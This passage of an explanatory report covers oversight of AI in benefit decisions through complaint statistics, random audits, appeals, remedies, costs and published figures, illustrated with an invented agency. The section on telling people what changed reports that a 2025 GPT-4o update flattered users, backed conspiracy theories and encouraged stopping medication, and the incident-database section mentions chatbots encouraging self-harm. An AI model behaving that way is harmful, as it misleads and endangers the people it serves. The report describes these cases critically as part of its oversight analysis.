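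| Shift workers' likelihood of reporting a harm, compared with other claimants | Expected share of reports | Likelihood ratio for 35% against that share |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 441 |
| 1.5 times | 27.3% | 4.2 |
| Twice | 33.3% | 1.1 |

If shift workers are 1.5 times as likely to report, the ratio falls below 20, and the agency has no strong evidence that the software treats them worse. If they are twice as likely, the reports are almost exactly what the agency should expect.

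The 2025 paper deals with this by having analysts state a limit on how much reporting could vary. Suppose a group files at most *b* times as many reports per harmful event as the whole population, and its share of reports is at least *β* times its share of the population. Then its risk of harm is at least *β*/*b* times the average. With *β* at 1.75 and *b* at 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. Analysts can't tell from the reports alone whether 1.25 is the right limit.

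The paper also gives a way to estimate what share of a group has been harmed, even when some reports come from members who were not. The share is at least (*β* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*), where *t* is how often harmed members report and *f* is how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the population's average reporting rate. The formula requires *t* to be larger than *f*. If *β* is 1.5, *t* is 2 and *f* is 1, at least half of the group has been harmed.

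The reference population matters too. If shift workers make up 20% of applicants but 30% of refused claimants, comparing the 35% with the 30% gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. The reports would then mostly reflect the agency's higher refusal rate for shift workers. The agency can find out whether that higher rate is right by checking random samples of refused claims from shift workers and from everyone else.

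### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and Gradu's team tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, the American government's database of possible vaccine side effects. The researchers compared 29 groups by age and sex, set *β* at 2 and accepted a 10% error rate. With the reports in their original order, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, by 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk.

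This suggests the test could have identified the group sooner, but the researchers already knew which side effect to examine. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had received the vaccine, because the official figures did not count people by age and sex together.

Their second trial used real 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large American lenders, with simulated reports. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt for their income. The researchers compared 115 groups defined by age, sex and race, and varied who was likely to report. The table gives the betting test's average results with *β* at 1.2.

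| Who mostly reports | Reports before the first alarm | Flagged group's risk of harm, compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 times |
| All refused applicants | 519 | 1.65 times |
| Refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 times |

The test found groups with a higher risk even when most reports came from people who had not suffered this harm. But it needed many more reports to detect stronger overrepresentation. Setting *β* to 1.8 increased the number needed in the first row from 638 to about 16,000. A faster test, whose error guarantee is only approximate, was less reliable. In one setting, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 5% above normal.

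An agency can start with a low *β* and raise it later without losing the error guarantee. The simulated applicants followed reporting rules that the researchers wrote, so the mortgage results don't show how real applicants would behave.

### False reports and silence

People who want to discredit a system, or to win attention for their own group, could send false reports. Suppose the agency has received 100 honest reports, 20 of them from shift workers. Adding 16 fake reports from shift workers would push the likelihood ratio above 20. If the fake reports arrived before any honest ones, six would be enough.

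The agency can make a false campaign harder by accepting only one report per decision and checking the reference number against its records. It should also verify a random sample of reports. It should check reports with identical wording but not reject them for that reason, because an advice group may have given real claimants a template. An alarm should lead to an investigation, so that a false campaign wastes some staff time but doesn't change anyone's benefits.

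Underreporting is harder to detect. If the software harms shift workers twice as often as other claimants, but those it harms are half as likely to report it, they will file 20% of the reports. This is the same as their share of applicants, so the test will probably never raise an alarm. People who have lost their homes, don't speak the agency's language or fear losing other benefits may be among the least likely to report.

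Overrepresentation also takes longer to detect in small groups. A group that makes up 2% of applicants and files 3.5% of reports is as overrepresented as the shift workers, but the same kind of test would need about 640 reports to flag it, rather than 50. The agency should therefore keep checking random samples of unchallenged decisions and ask community organisations about groups it rarely hears from.

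### Privacy

The agency can't test whether its software treats an ethnic group worse unless it knows which reports come from that group. VAERS reports did not include race or ethnicity, so the researchers could not examine either. But a claimant may not want to give this information to an agency that has just refused them money.

Removing names may not be enough to protect people. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from data that an organisation has tried to anonymise. If a town has one deaf claimant under 25, a table of complaints by town, age and disability could identify them. The agency could make personal questions optional, store the answers separately from the benefits file, and let only a small independent team link the two. It should also avoid publishing figures for very small groups.

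### Who runs the reporting channel

The 2026 paper by Dai and Raji's team sets out the choices in designing a reporting channel. The most important is who runs it. A developer can change its own system quickly, but may ignore or hide awkward results. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, can change how its staff use it and press the developer to fix it. An outside body can be more independent, but it usually has less information and no direct control, and it may run out of money.

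| Other choices | Options | What the benefits agency might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Users only, or anyone the system affects | Claimants, relatives, advisers and staff |
| How people find the channel | Advertising, or a link after each decision | A link and phone number in every decision letter |
| What a report covers | One event, or a problem that develops over time | Either, with the decision number if there is one |
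| How to handle uneven reporting | Accept it, make assumptions or verify a sample | Verify a sample |
| What triggers action | A statistical result, or a pattern that an analyst notices | Either, or one report of serious harm |
| How to follow up | A public notice, or a message to those who reported | Both |

The paper recommends connecting reports to action, so the agency should decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm. For example, it could give the named manager 14 days to fix the fault, order more investigation or publish reasons for doing neither. If the developer controls the software, the contract should also set a deadline for the developer's reply.

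### Find the cause and check the repair

The AI may not be the cause of a recurring fault. AFCA sorts causes into people, communications, policies and procedures, and systems. If the agency finds that it wrongly refuses shift workers more often, the software may be misreading back payments, or the claim form may not ask for the right payslips, which retraining the AI would not fix. Investigators could run the same claims with and without the missing payslips to see which explanation is right.

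Reports about Waymo's driverless taxis show why the agency has to keep counting complaints after a repair. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo taxi driving around a school bus. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the federal vehicle safety regulator opened an investigation the next month, citing a media report, and that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing stopped buses. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer wrote that five of the 19 cases happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place.

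In December, Waymo issued a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The reports had contributed to the recall, but violations continued after it, the district told Education Week (2026). By late January the district had counted 23 cases. For the same reason, the benefits agency should keep testing its software on old claims with back payments, and watch whether complaints about such claims fall as a share of decisions.

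### Reopen similar cases

Repairing the software doesn't help people it has already refused. AFCA investigated a financial firm that had wrongly sent notices refusing customers' requests for help with debts they couldn't pay. Staff had made mistakes, and wrongly coded entries had triggered automatic letters that nobody reviewed. The firm searched its records and found 228 wrong notices sent between 2022 and 2024. It contacted the customers, reassessed their requests where appropriate, promised to refund fees caused by the error, and added safeguards to its system.

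Making people apply for this kind of help may leave many out. Another firm failed to act on 2,315 error reports about customers' credit records. It invited the affected customers to ask for an assessment of their losses, and 92 had done so by February 2025. The firm had offered 58 of them more than A$70,000 in total.

The benefits agency could search for every refusal in which the software counted an unusually large payment as monthly income. If it found 2,000, checking each for 15 minutes would take 500 hours. If 600 were wrong and each claimant was owed £150, the agency would owe £90,000. It should pay them without requiring an appeal, even if the deadline has passed.

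Fixing wider faults can help far more people than resolving individual complaints. Insurance Business' *Financial complaints top 100,000 again as issues persist* reports that AFCA had received around 570,000 complaints since it began, while its work on wider faults had brought over A$392 million to more than 5.4 million people. That is an average of only about A$73 per person.

### Public databases and duties to act

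Public databases of AI incidents collect reports about many systems. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository. They rely on news stories, public submissions or both. An agency about to buy a system can use them to look up how similar systems have failed elsewhere.

Complaints are much less useful for measuring how often a system fails. Mengesha and colleagues found that databases compiled from news stories are skewed towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English. A single entry may also cover one person or thousands. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases and the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025.

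The databases also lack the records needed to find a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they don't contain activity logs or details of the system and its tools. Listing an incident in a database also doesn't require anyone to repair the system or reopen the case.

| | Public AI incident databases | Reports under the EU's AI Act | AFCA's work on recurring faults |
|---|---|---|---|
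| Where reports come from | News stories and the public | Developers and, in some cases, operators | Customers' complaints |
| What they cover | Almost any AI harm, sometimes near misses | Serious incidents | Faults likely to affect other customers |
| What must follow | Nothing | Investigation by the authorities | AFCA reports the fault to regulators and works with the firm on repairs and compensation |
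| What the public sees | The entries | No duty to publish the reports | Totals and case studies that don't name the firm |

Article 73 of the AI Act normally requires serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported within 15 days. The deadline is ten days for a death and two for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a benefits system might qualify. The agency still needs its own process because an error such as misreading a back payment might not qualify, even if it affected 600 people.

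### Tell people what changed

People are more likely to keep reporting problems if they can see that doing so makes a difference. AFCA does not fully show them this. AFCA's *Systemic issues* explains that investigations into wider faults are confidential, so AFCA can't keep complainants informed about them.

OpenAI was more open about a fault in ChatGPT in April 2025. After an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, people complained on social media that it flattered users too much, supported conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week and published an account of what went wrong. Dai and Raji's team suggest that the complaints worked partly because they were easy to share, and because likes and reposts showed how many people had the same problem. Reports of delusions that developed over weeks of conversation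 did not lead to such a quick fix, perhaps because there was no single update to withdraw.

Few people will share a post about a misread payslip, so the benefits agency can't rely on publicity to learn of such a fault. After fixing the software, it could write to everyone who reported the problem and publish a short notice with the dates of the fault, the number of refusals it reopened and the amount it repaid. The notice should also tell claimants how to ask for a review if they think the agency's search missed them.

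## Measure whether the arrangement works and what it costs

An agency can carry out every step described so far and still leave most wrongly refused claimants without their money. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so the invented benefits agency should first ask how many wrong refusals remain after review, appeals and repairs. Six measures can help it find out, but each can mislead on its own.

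| Measure | What it is for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | Finding out how often reviewers notice a wrong output | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Errors found by re-examining unappealed decisions at random | Estimating how many people the agency wrongly refused without hearing from them | Investigators who read only the file will miss facts that were never in it |
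| Appeal rate by group | Seeing who uses the right to appeal | A low rate can mean good decisions or an appeal process that people can't use |
| Reversal rate | Seeing how often appeals succeed | It depends on who appeals and how the appeal body judges them |
| Time to remedy | Finding out how long people wait for their money | It leaves out everyone who never gets a remedy |
| Recommendations carried out | Checking whether the agency acts on what it learns | Ten easy changes count for more than one difficult one |

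The measures are more useful together. Suppose claimants who need an interpreter appeal against 4% of their refusals, and other claimants against 12%. If random checks find the same share of wrong refusals in both groups, something is probably stopping people who need an interpreter from appealing. If the share is a third as high among people who need an interpreter, their lower appeal rate may just reflect fewer wrong refusals.

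### Re-examine refusals at random

US states have randomly checked refusals of unemployment insurance for years. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, a guide from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), explains that each state samples at least 150 cases a year for each of three types of refusal: those based on the worker's past earnings, the reason for leaving the job, and continuing conditions such as looking for work. Over the past ten years, between 9% and 19% of refusals were wrong.

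Investigators reread the file, interview people and collect new evidence, then work out what the decision should have been. According to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, they also record what caused each error and who was responsible.

The interviews are expensive, but a cheaper check can miss most of the errors. In *Denied Claims Accuracy Pilot Project*, Woodbury and Vroman (2000) compared full investigations with an existing paperwork review in five states. They tried several ways of improving the paperwork review, but it flagged at most 41% of the wrong refusals that did not concern past earnings. If a fifth of the benefits agency's refusals were wrong, a check that caught 41% of them would put the figure at about 8%.

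The agency also has to decide what counts as an error. In 2023, 97% of California's refusals over past earnings contained an error, but only about 26% were wrong refusals. In most of the other cases, the state had mishandled a further check of the worker's earnings, but the worker would not have qualified anyway. Both figures are useful, but confusing them would make wrong refusals seem nearly four times as common as they were.

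Recording the causes of errors can show whether better software would help. In Georgia, about 35% of refusals based on past earnings were wrong, compared with 11% nationally, and incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors. An AI that read the same records perfectly would still wrongly refuse people. O'Rourke warns against using these figures to rank states, because their eligibility rules differ.

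In a specimen report from the Department of Labor, investigators examined 128 refusals over past earnings and found that 11.55% were wrong, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Estimates for smaller groups would be even less precise. NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) notes that states would need to collect more data to compare wrong refusals by race, gender or language.

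### What a high reversal rate can mean

An appeal body may overturn 70% of the decisions it hears because the first decisions are poor or because the body is generous. The rate can also be this high when most first decisions are right, if only people with strong cases appeal.

As with the American insurance appeals, the success rate of appeals over Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit, can't show how many of the people who didn't appeal would have won. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) left 780,000 PIP awards unchanged between April 2013 and September 2020 after claimants asked it to reconsider. Only 46% of those claimants went on to appeal, and 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded. JUSTICE thinks many people with good cases gave up because they found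 the process confusing and stressful, and it is probably right.

A high reversal rate can also occur alongside a good accuracy score. LeadingAge, an American association of non-profit care providers, reports that a contractor reviewing requests for home health care under Medicare had an accuracy rate of 97.7% in the 2024 financial year. Yet 51.6% of first-level appeals succeeded, up from 35.4% a year earlier. Both figures can be correct if few people appeal or if those who do send new documents. Refusals may also be wrong more often than decisions overall. If the accuracy rate covered all requests, 84.4% of which the contractor approved, and every error was a wrong refusal, about 15% of refusals would be wrong.

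A low overturn rate is just as ambiguous. Independent reviewers in California overturned 12.7% of refusals of medical treatment for injured workers in 2024, when they received 199,651 applications, according to Insurance Journal (2025). About four-fifths of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded that year. California's rate may be lower because its insurers make better first decisions, but it may also be lower because its reviewers are stricter or its workers are more willing to pursue weak cases.

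The benefits agency can investigate each explanation separately. Random checks of unappealed refusals show how good the first decisions are. To find out whether the appeal body is unusually generous, the agency could send 100 decided appeals to a second panel without revealing the results. The appeal body should record whether each successful appeal depended on new evidence, since a reversal based on a payslip the agency already had points to a different fault from one based on a payslip it had never seen.

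### How many wrong refusals remain

The agency can combine some of these measures to estimate how many wrong refusals are left:

wrong refusals remaining = *W* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a* × *s*) × (1 − *r*)

Here *W* is the number of wrong refusals the AI proposes, and *c* is the share of them that reviewers catch. Of the people whose wrong refusals get past the reviewers, *a* is the share who appeal, and *s* is the share of those appellants who win. Of the errors that remain, *r* is the share that the agency fixes by reopening similar cases.

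All the numbers in this example are invented. The AI proposes 4,000 wrong refusals a year, and reviewers catch a quarter of them, which leaves 3,000. A tenth of the people affected appeal and 80% of those win, so appeals correct 240 refusals. The agency reopens no other cases, so 2,760 people remain without money they are owed.

Suppose the agency raises its reviewers' catch rate to 50% and makes appealing easier, so that 40% of the people it has wrongly refused appeal. Reviewers now miss 2,000 errors and appeals correct 640 of them, so 1,360 remain. If the agency then finds and fixes half of those by reopening similar cases, 680 remain. The next table shows the original arrangement with one change at a time.

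| Change to the original arrangement | Wrong refusals remaining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,760 | – |
| Every justified appeal succeeds, instead of 80% | 2,700 | 60 |
| 40% of wrongly refused people appeal, instead of 10% | 2,040 | 720 |
| Reviewers catch 50% of errors, instead of 25% | 1,840 | 920 |
| The agency reopens cases and fixes half of what remains | 1,380 | 1,380 |

Reopening similar cases helps the most people because it reaches those who never appealed. Even a perfect appeal body would help only 60 more people, because so few appeal. But this ranking depends on the size of each change, and fixing half of the remaining errors is ambitious. The agency can do it only if many errors share causes it can search for.

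In the invented agency's best arrangement, appeals and reopened cases would remove 66% of the errors that got past reviewers, which real results suggest is ambitious. In the pilot that Woodbury and Vroman studied, corrections by the states and their appeal bodies removed between 14% and 30% of the wrong refusals, depending on the reason for refusal. The share of refusals that were wrong fell from 16.0% to 11.2% for those over past earnings, from 8.7% to 6.4% for those over leaving a job, and from 15.0% to 12.9% for those over continuing conditions.

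The formula leaves out people the AI wrongly approves and correct refusals that reviewers or appeal bodies mistakenly reverse. In an earlier example, reviewers who caught half of the wrong refusals also reversed 800 correct ones. The formula also gives a £20 mistake the same weight as the loss of a home.

It also ignores the harm caused by delay. An officer who catches an error before the refusal letter goes out spares the claimant any wait, but someone whose case the agency reopens may have gone a year without the money. An agency whose claimants have no savings might therefore improve its reviews first, even though reopening cases would correct more refusals.

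### What oversight costs

The Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program* (2024) reports that investigating a randomly selected refused claim takes about 6.7 hours of staff time at $58.13 an hour, or roughly $390. Nationally, 11% of refusals based on past earnings are wrong, so finding one takes about nine investigations and costs about $3,500. Woodbury and Vroman estimated that each such error cost a worker $2,430 on average in 1998. Random checks are an expensive way to correct individual cases, but they also provide information about the cases that weren't checked.

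States investigate about 47,000 paid and refused claims a year. The Department of Labor values the time this takes at $32.5 million, including $9 million for employers and other third parties. That is about 0.1% of the $26.9 billion in benefits listed for the 2023 reporting year in its *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*.

In Britain, an independent appeal can cost much more than an internal one. The DWP spent an average of £82 on each PIP reconsideration in 2024–25, according to the UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2025). A social security tribunal case cost an average of £1,091 in 2021–22, up from £257 in 2013–14, according to an earlier ministerial answer in the UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Written Question*. These averages cover different years and kinds of case, and the tribunal figure includes appeals that ended without a hearing.

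The tribunal's average cost per case rose because the number of cases it closed fell from 543,609 to 91,690 over the same period, while its total cost fell only from £140 million to £100 million. Benefits and Work's *£1,000 cost per benefits appeal is a massive money saver for DWP* argues that compulsory reconsideration saved money by wearing claimants down until they gave up. The site campaigns for claimants, and other changes may have contributed. Even so, an agency that judges its appeals by total cost can look more efficient when people with good cases stop appealing.

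The tribunal's budget also covers only part of the cost. Benefits and Work's *DWP spent over £700 million on disability benefits appeals* reports what the department itself spent on reconsiderations and appeals over about ten years, excluding hearings.

The next table compares ways of improving the invented agency's original arrangement. The two British prices are real, and everything else in the table is invented. Staff cost £40 an hour, and two unjustified appeals arrive for each justified one. Doubling the time for each review, from 7.5 to 15 minutes, doubles the catch rate. To reopen cases, the agency spends 6.7 hours investigating each of 500 refusals to find common faults, then 15 minutes checking each of 4,600 similar files.

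| Change | Extra cost a year | Cost for each wrong refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Double the time for each review | £100,000 | £109 |
| Reopen similar cases | £180,000 | £130 |
| Raise the appeal rate to 40%, at £82 an appeal | £221,000 | £308 |
| Raise the appeal rate to 40%, at £1,091 an appeal | £2.9 million | £4,091 |

The prices in this table are a better argument for settling simple mistakes internally and sending the remaining disputes to the independent appeal body than for closing that body. Closing it would be a mistake, because claimants who disagree with the agency need someone else to decide, and their appeals can reveal faults that help the agency identify which cases to reopen. JUSTICE accepted that its own proposals would give the tribunal more work, at least at first, because they were meant to get more people to appeal.

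Budgets usually leave out claimants' time. If the 2,700 extra appeals took five hours each, claimants would spend 13,500 hours on them, as much as nine full-time staff work in a year. The American random checks take an hour of each claimant's time. The Department of Labor values that hour at $10.37, about a fifth of the value it gives an hour of an employer's time, and claimants receive no payment for it. When an agency pays people to take part in oversight, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that it not count the money when deciding whether they qualify for benefits.

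Review can also delay decisions for people who are entitled to help. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour when they can't provide oversight in time. The agency would then pay some people who do not qualify, so it should set how long a claim must wait before the presumption applies.

Money spent on oversight also can't be spent on improving the AI. Halving the AI's wrong refusals to 2,000 would leave 1,380 uncorrected under the original arrangement, the same number as reopening cases would, and the claimants it no longer wrongly refused wouldn't have to wait. If the developer could do this for less than £180,000 a year, the agency should pay for it first. But the agency has to know what is going wrong before it can order a repair, and it learns this from random checks and appeals. A better AI would still make some mistakes, and people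 would need a way to challenge them.

Agencies should add up these costs before they buy the AI. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that oversight will probably offset some of the efficiency agencies hope for. If the software would save £400,000 a year in staff time but need £500,000 of oversight, the agency can't justify it as a way to save money. If the agency left out the oversight, the claimants it wrongly refused would bear the cost instead.

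### When staff work to the measure

Managers may improve a figure without improving the decisions behind it. If the agency rewards a high catch rate for planted errors, whoever plants them can make them obvious. If it sets a target for time to remedy, staff may settle the easiest cases first and leave difficult ones for months.

The reversal rate can fall when an agency concedes its weakest cases before a hearing. The DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour in 13% of PIP appeals lodged. An agency should be free to concede early, because people get their money sooner, but it should count these cases alongside the appeals it loses, since both began with a decision it could not defend.

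Someone outside the team should choose the random sample and plant the errors. Sudden changes also need an explanation. For instance, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise senior staff to investigate when reviewers suddenly start overruling the AI less often.

### What to publish

An operator can publish figures that reveal little, as American health insurers did in their first compulsory reports on treatment approvals. The insurers had to post their 2025 data by 31 March 2026, but KFF found that the rules let them combine all medical items and services, except prescription drugs, into one set of figures. Healthcare Dive reports that insurers had to give only percentages, not the number of requests, and that they used inconsistent formats.

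Combining different types of decision into one rate can hide a serious problem. If the benefits agency refuses 5% of its housing claims and 65% of its disability claims, and a quarter of all claims are for disability, its overall refusal rate is an unremarkable 20%.

The American regulator has started to close some of these gaps. According to Word & Brown's *Insurer Prior Authorization Denial Rates Top 18%* (2026), it told insurers to put the data where people can reach it through ordinary website navigation. It has also proposed requiring insurers to report the numbers behind the percentages.

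A headline figure can leave out wrong refusals. The Department of Labor's main table for unemployment insurance puts overpayments at 12.65% of spending in 2025 and underpayments at 0.50%. The underpayment figure excludes money owed to people whom states wrongly refused, which the department measures separately. Woodbury and Vroman estimated that wrong refusals cost workers an amount equal to about 3% of all regular benefits paid in 1998. A minister who saw only the main table would have good reason to tighten the rules and little reason to look for people who should have been paid.

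The benefits agency could publish the following every three months, with separate figures for each type of decision:

- the number of decisions, refusals, overrides, appeals and reversals
- the results of random checks and planted errors, with the sample sizes and margins of error
- the typical wait for a remedy, and the estimated number of people still without one
- appeal and error rates for each group large enough to report without identifying anyone
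- the dates of software changes and known faults
- each recommendation it has received, with the date it finished the work or its reason for refusing

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would use such reports to reconsider whether an agency should keep the AI. The benefits agency could decide in advance when to suspend the AI, for example if more than 10% of its refusals are wrong in each of two successive reports.

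### Match oversight to the stakes

Few systems need every measure described here. For AI agents, *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends letting operators automate low-risk actions, having a person confirm medium-risk ones, and having an independent person or system verify high-risk ones. The benefits agency could use a similar scale.

| What a mistake can do | Example | Suitable oversight |
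|---|---|---|
| Cause a small loss that the agency can soon correct | Copying the wrong figure from a payslip | A test before launch and after each update, regular samples, and an easy way to report mistakes |
| Leave someone without money for weeks | Refusing a new claim | A reviewer with time to check, a full notice, an internal appeal and then an independent one |
| Cost someone their home or reputation | Stopping payments or alleging fraud | All of that, plus a call to the claimant before the decision takes effect, automatic outside review, and a panel that can suspend the system |

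The number of people affected and the harm to each of them call for different remedies. If software underpays 500,000 people by £2, the total loss is £1 million, but hardly anyone will appeal, so the agency needs a good way to find the fault and repay everyone automatically. If software wrongly stops payments to ten families, the total loss may be under £50,000, but each family needs someone who can restore the money that day.

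### What a small operator can share or leave out

Suppose a small council refuses 300 hardship grants a year with an AI's help. Investigating 30 of those refusals at 6.7 hours each would take about 200 hours. If six were wrong, the council's true error rate could be from about 10% to 37%. If five similar councils using the same software pooled their samples and found 30 errors in 150 cases, the range for the group would narrow to about 14% to 27%.

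American states already share some of this work. The Department of Labor supplies them with computers, a database and software for recording their investigations. The ten states with the fewest claims check 360 payments a year instead of 480, but they check as many refusals as the others. This makes sense because an estimate's precision depends mainly on the sample size, and much less on how many claims the state handles.

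Small operators could also share a set of test cases, a technical adviser, a panel of affected people and an outside appeal body. A shared panel should include people from each operator's area, because one council's form may confuse claimants even if the software works well everywhere else. Each operator still has to keep its own records and name someone who can stop its system.

The council can skip the statistical test for patterns in complaints, since one person can read them all. It may not need a permanent panel if it consults applicants before buying the software and again after a few months. However small it is, it should still tell people why it refused them and which data it used, give a staff member the time and authority to change the decision, and offer an appeal to someone outside the team. If it can't afford to do this for 300 refusals a year, it should decide the grants without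 AI.
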